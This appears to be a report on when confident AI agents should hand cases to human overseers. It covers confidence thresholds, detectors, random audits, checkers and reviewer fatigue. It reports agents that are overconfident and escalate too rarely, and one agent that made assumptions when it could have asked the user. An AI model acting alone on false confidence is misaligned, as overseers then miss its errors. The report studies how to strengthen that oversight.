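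One possible safeguard is an out-of-distribution detector in front of the router. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes sending every flagged input straight to the human, because the router is less reliable on such inputs. Developers can adjust how unusual an input must be to be flagged, since the machine may still outperform the human on mildly unfamiliar cases. The weaknesses of detectors described earlier also apply here.

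Learned deferral also relies on humans being good at unfamiliar cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that experiments with people have rarely examined distribution shift. It cites one that did, by Chiang and Yin, who found that people relied on an AI more on out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate. If a clinician sees the machine's answer before judging an escalated case, an estimate of the clinician's accuracy based on readings made without that answer could therefore be too high.

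## What do these results imply for agents that act alone when confident?

Confidence thresholds, detectors and learned routers all let a machine decide when to involve a human. The argument against relying only on an agent's own confidence for this is that the confidence is often too high in a new setting, and the agent may not notice that the setting is new. Because the agent acts alone when its confidence is above the threshold, it escalates too rarely in the settings where its developers have tested it least.

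### How strong is the argument?

Recent tests mostly find that agents are overconfident, but they don't always link this to new settings. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing a command-line task before they started. All overestimated it, by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the gaps grew by only 2 to 3 points. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present on the easier tasks, where a developer could have measured and corrected it.

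Some models are underconfident. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, and its confidence clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B underestimated their accuracy in most conditions. Overconfidence also doesn't always lead a model to act alone. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its accuracy at 97%, at least 17 points too high, but its threshold for acting was so high that it tended to escalate anyway. An operator has less reason to worry about one of these models wrongly acting alone, at least until a shift is large enough to offset its underconfidence or high threshold.

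A confidence estimate can also keep ranking answers well after a shift that ruins its calibration, as one trained on trivia did when it was applied to arithmetic. A few dozen labels may then be enough to reset the threshold, but somebody has to realize they are needed. A good ranking can also come too late to prevent damage. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average but succeeded 31% of the time. Their confidence hardly predicted failure early on and became useful only near the end.

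Detectors often catch a new setting when its inputs are very different from the training data, and a batch of 50 inputs can reveal a change that one input can't. New subtypes of familiar cases are harder to detect, and a change in the rules may not affect the inputs. Agents may also notice a problem without asking about it. In a trial on ten research tasks, *Position* (2026) found that a GPT-5-mini agent with a tool for asking the user tended to make assumptions instead when critical resources were unavailable.

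An agent's behaviour sometimes shows that a question is hard better than its stated confidence does. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave agents questions about a synthetic set of financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with the whole folder. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 89% to 78%. With the whole folder, it used up its search budget on 55% of the questions and had to be told to answer. It got 72% of those right, compared with 87% of the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro never ran out of budget, and its error rate rose from 15% to 33%. An exhausted budget could therefore trigger escalation for Fable 5 but not for Gemini. Sánchez warns that several of the study's conclusions depend on how the answers were graded.

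An operator can't take a lack of requests for help as a sign of success, because an agent that is confidently wrong in a setting may ask as rarely as one that has mastered it. The argument doesn't prove that an agent will fail in any particular new setting.

### Errors that nobody counts

Escalation also determines which errors people see. In the earlier 1,000-case example, suppose again that the system would have been wrong on half of the cases it escalated:

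| | Before the shift | After the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalated cases | 200 | 300 |
| System wrong on these | 100 (50%) | 150 (50%) |
| Cases the system handled alone | 800 | 700 |
| System wrong on these | 24 (3%) | 175 (25%) |

The human reviewers see only the escalated cases, where the system's error rate is 50% both before and after the shift. An operator who judged the system by those cases would conclude that its accuracy had not changed. Some of the 175 errors will be discovered through complaints or accidents, perhaps months later.

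The share of errors that a confidence threshold misses depends on the model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that on RewardBench, which tests models as judges of other models' answers, GPT-4.1 had at least 90% confidence in 53% of its errors. Escalating only answers below 90% confidence would have missed all of those. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share was 14%, partly because it reached 90% confidence on far fewer answers.

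Statisticians have known about versions of this problem for decades. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to Begg and Greenes's 1983 work on "verification bias", which arises when only some patients get the test that settles their diagnosis. In machine learning, Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it in 2017 as the "selective labels" problem. A standard example is bail, where a court can't observe whether a defendant it keeps in jail would have reoffended. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most.

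Retraining can make confident errors permanent. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a system that learns only from the actions it carries out. If it wrongly scores an action as worthless, it never tries the action and so never corrects the score. Similarly, a system that learns only from escalated cases gets no correction for its confident errors, because it doesn't escalate them. The remedy is to give every case some minimum chance of review, however confident the system is.

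### What random audits buy

The calculation used earlier to certify selective risk also works for audits. If humans review 300 randomly chosen actions that an agent took alone and find no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, $n$ audits without an error put the rate below $3/n$. One error raises the limit by more than half:

| Audited actions | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
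| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

If an error is as bad as ten escalations, acting alone is better than escalating when fewer than 10% of actions are wrong, so 30 audits that find no errors are enough to justify it. If an error is as bad as 100 escalations, about 300 such audits are needed.

These limits hold only for the mixture of cases that the auditors sampled. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions belong to a new kind of task on which half of its actions are wrong, and it makes no other errors. The overall error rate is 0.5%, and 300 audits will find no errors 22% of the time. The auditors would then correctly conclude that the overall rate is below 1%, even though half of the agent's actions on the new tasks are wrong. Sampling each kind of task separately avoids this problem if the operator can tell the kinds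 apart. Sampling also has to continue, because last month's audits cannot detect a shift that happened yesterday.

Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only half, 300 audits that find no errors put the error rate below about 2%, not 1%. Rare errors may be especially easy to miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment that varied how common positive cases were among the cases used to give reviewers feedback. This changed the reviewers' labels even though positive cases were equally common in the real work.

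Audits can also adjust the escalation threshold. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, have humans review every decision below the threshold and a random share $\gamma$ of those above it. Whenever a reviewer finds an error, the threshold changes by

$$\eta\,\frac{1-\pi-\alpha}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that this decision had of getting a review, $\alpha$ is the share of errors that may escape review, and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and $\gamma$ is 5%. An error below the threshold lowers it by $0.1\eta$, while an error found by a spot check raises it by $17\eta$, because each such error stands for about 19 others that nobody checked.

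Gibbs and colleagues proved that the share of errors escaping review differs from the target by at most $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)/n$, where $n$ is the expected number of errors. The proof makes no assumptions about the data and doesn't require calibrated confidence. With $\eta$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.05, the difference is at most 4 points after 1,000 errors but could be 40 points after 100, so the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The guarantee also limits only the share of errors that escape, so if a shift makes errors eight times as common, eight times as many can get through. A variant instead limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. Both versions assume that the reviewer is always right.

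### Which other measures depend on the agent's confidence?

Random audits find errors only after the agent has acted, so operators also need measures that work earlier. After fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Data & Society (2026) concluded that auditing agents afterwards, monitoring them live and constraining them beforehand are all necessary but limited.

| Measure | Does it work if the agent is wrongly confident? | Main cost |
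| --- | --- | --- |
| Random audits | Yes, after the fact | Reviewers' time |
| Human approval for irreversible actions | Yes, if the rules cover the action | Delays and upkeep |
| Narrow autonomy in each new setting | Yes, if the operator knows the setting is new | Lost savings at the start |
| Separate checker | Partly, because it may miss the same errors | Computing and false alarms |
| Alarm on the escalation rate | Only if confidence also changes | False alarms |
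| Spare human capacity | No, it helps only once the agent asks | Idle staff |

Letting an agent act alone only when its actions are easy to reverse reduces the harm from overconfidence but doesn't make the agent less overconfident. If an error is as bad as $R$ escalations and the agent's confidence is too high by $m$, wrongly keeping a case is on average at most $Rm$ escalations worse than escalating it. When confidence is 20 percentage points too high, this limit is 0.4 escalations if undoing an error is as burdensome as two escalations, and 20 if it is as burdensome as 100. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action.

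Such limits could require little human review. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, so a human would have to approve about eight in every 1,000. But if irreversible actions were spread at random, 80% of tasks with 200 actions would stop for approval at least once. Anthropic also used Claude to decide which actions were irreversible, and an approval rule could repeat any mistakes Claude made.

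If an agent starts with narrow autonomy, the operator gets labels for every case, including those the agent would have handled confidently. In the 1,000-case example, escalating the first 30 cases would give up about 17 units of savings if there were no shift. It would also provide enough confident answers for the 20-case test described earlier. If the operator escalates everything after a failed test, and nothing else would have revealed the problem within the 1,000 cases, escalating the first 30 is worthwhile when the chance of such a shift is above about 3%. Starting narrow requires recognizing that a setting is new, which can be difficult. A new hospital is obvious, but a coding agent's user may not know that a project is unusual.

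People tend to give an agent more autonomy as they gain experience with it. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they hadn't simply stopped watching. But their experience with an agent on old projects is weak evidence of how well it will do on a new one.

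A separate checker can block an action even if the agent has no doubts. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the agent's actions, and each was asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of them. Of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, testers caught six (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding human approval to the classifier would therefore have reduced misses only from 116 to 110. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

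A checker built on the agent's own model probably shares more of its blind spots than other checkers do. Kaddour and colleagues' bug-hunting reviewers ran the same model as the agent and remained overconfident. A distribution shift can also make both the agent and the checker less accurate. If 5% of an agent's actions are wrong and the checker misses 11% of those errors, 0.55% of all actions are undetected errors. If a shift raises the error rate to 25% and the miss rate to 50%, undetected errors rise to 12.5% of all actions.

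A separate rule can also decide when an agent should ask for help. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) trained such a rule. It kept missed requests within a limit and made far fewer unnecessary requests than the agent did when it decided for itself. A trained rule still needs testing in each new setting.

An alarm on the escalation rate is the easiest measure to add, but it relies on the same confidence estimates that may be wrong. It is most useful when a shift makes the agent underconfident and its requests for help suddenly rise. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout shows why an operator then needs spare staff, who may have little to do on ordinary days.

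Better scheduling of agents' questions can reduce the number of staff needed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models several agents that share one human. Each agent can keep working or searching while it waits, and it withdraws its question if it finds the answer first. In simulations, coordinating the agents' questions cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three simple rules. The model assumes that each agent knows what information it is missing, which an overconfident agent may not.

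### The limits of human overseers

Most of these measures rely on an attentive human. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the attention, judgement and skill that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which observed that operators of highly automated systems get little practice for the rare moments when they must take over.

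Self-triggered escalation weakens human review if the agent asks constantly, which tires reviewers, or rarely, which leaves them out of practice when a hard case arrives. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's ordinary permission requests but reject 39% of its proposed plans, so they may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

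Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve plans that sound confident, developers treat those approvals as signs of success, and training then makes the agent's plans sound even more confident. If this happens, approvals will be poor labels for recalibrating the agent.

Their proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, rotating staff between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers catch them, which would give an auditor the catch rate needed for the arithmetic above. These remedies take time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

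The paper presents an argument but doesn't test these remedies, and much of its evidence comes from older automation, self-reports and studies of chatbots. People might adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions, so they have to follow a plan as it unfolds. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how much people's oversight will decline.

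Escalation can also change the human's decision. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic, 2025) found that hiding doubtful AI predictions from clinicians partly prevented the harm from wrong predictions. But when clinicians learned that the AI had abstained, they missed more patients who needed treatment than when they worked without AI. This is another reason not to base the threshold on clinicians' unaided accuracy.

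### The case for keeping the confidence signal

Fixed limits also fail in new settings, because people write them in advance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work in novel situations or for irreversible actions. Strict limits also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent from the rest of the computer as safe but laborious, since each new capability needs configuring. Users who tire of restrictions may remove them, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

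An imperfect confidence signal can catch cases that no rule covers. Liu and Du (2026), in *LoMASA*, tested a sales assistant that combines confidence thresholds with pricing rules it can't override. In simulated negotiations, 49 risky decisions fell outside the rules, so the rules alone flagged none of them. The full system sent 11 to a manager and 23 to a salesperson, and missed 15. It also sent the manager 90 cases unnecessarily. Liu and Du set the thresholds on data similar in kind to the test data, so the result doesn't show how well the signal would work under distribution shift.

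Even a badly degraded signal can be worth keeping if the alternative is no signal. In the 1,000-case example, acting on every case after the shift would cause 325 errors and cost 3,250 units. Using the miscalibrated threshold reduces the cost to 2,050, and escalating everything reduces it to 1,000. An operator with enough reviewers should therefore suspend autonomy until the threshold has been recalibrated on new labels. An operator with too few reviewers is still better off using the threshold than acting on every case, and can use random audits to estimate how many errors it misses.
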